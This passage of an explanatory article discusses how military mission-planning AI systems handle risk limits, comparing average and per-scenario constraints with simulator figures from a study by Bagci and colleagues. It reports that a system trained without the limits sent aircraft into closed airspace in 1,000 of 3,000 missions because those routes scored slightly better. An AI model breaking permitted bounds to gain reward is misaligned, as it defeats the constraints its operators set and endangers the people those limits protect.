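If the 5 per cent is an average, the cautious plan is acceptable in both situations and scores 0.8. If it applies to each situation separately, the planner must stand down in B, and the average score falls to 0.55. A commander about to fly in situation B would presumably want to know which reading the software used.

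The difference also appeared in the simulator. One system trained to stay within a limit on average broke it in 3.9 per cent of its test missions overall, but in 19.5 per cent of those in one scenario. Bagci and colleagues' method, which aims to stay within the limit in every scenario, recommended plans that broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions, and in no more than 2.5 per cent of missions in any scenario. However, the aircraft did not carry out the attack in 26 per cent of missions, and one plan that never broke a limit also never destroyed a target.

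In the same study, a system trained without the limits in its objective broke at least one of them in 1,325 of 3,000 missions. In 1,000 of these, aircraft entered closed airspace, where routes scored slightly better than the permitted routes the systems had found.

This kind of testing depends on someone having already chosen the right number. Each scenario has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one takes the survival rate below 90 per cent. A commander willing to accept light losses might agree to "at least 90 per cent must survive" without realising that it allows none. Simulating more missions wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, but reading the objective back to the commander as "no crewed aircraft may be lost" probably would.
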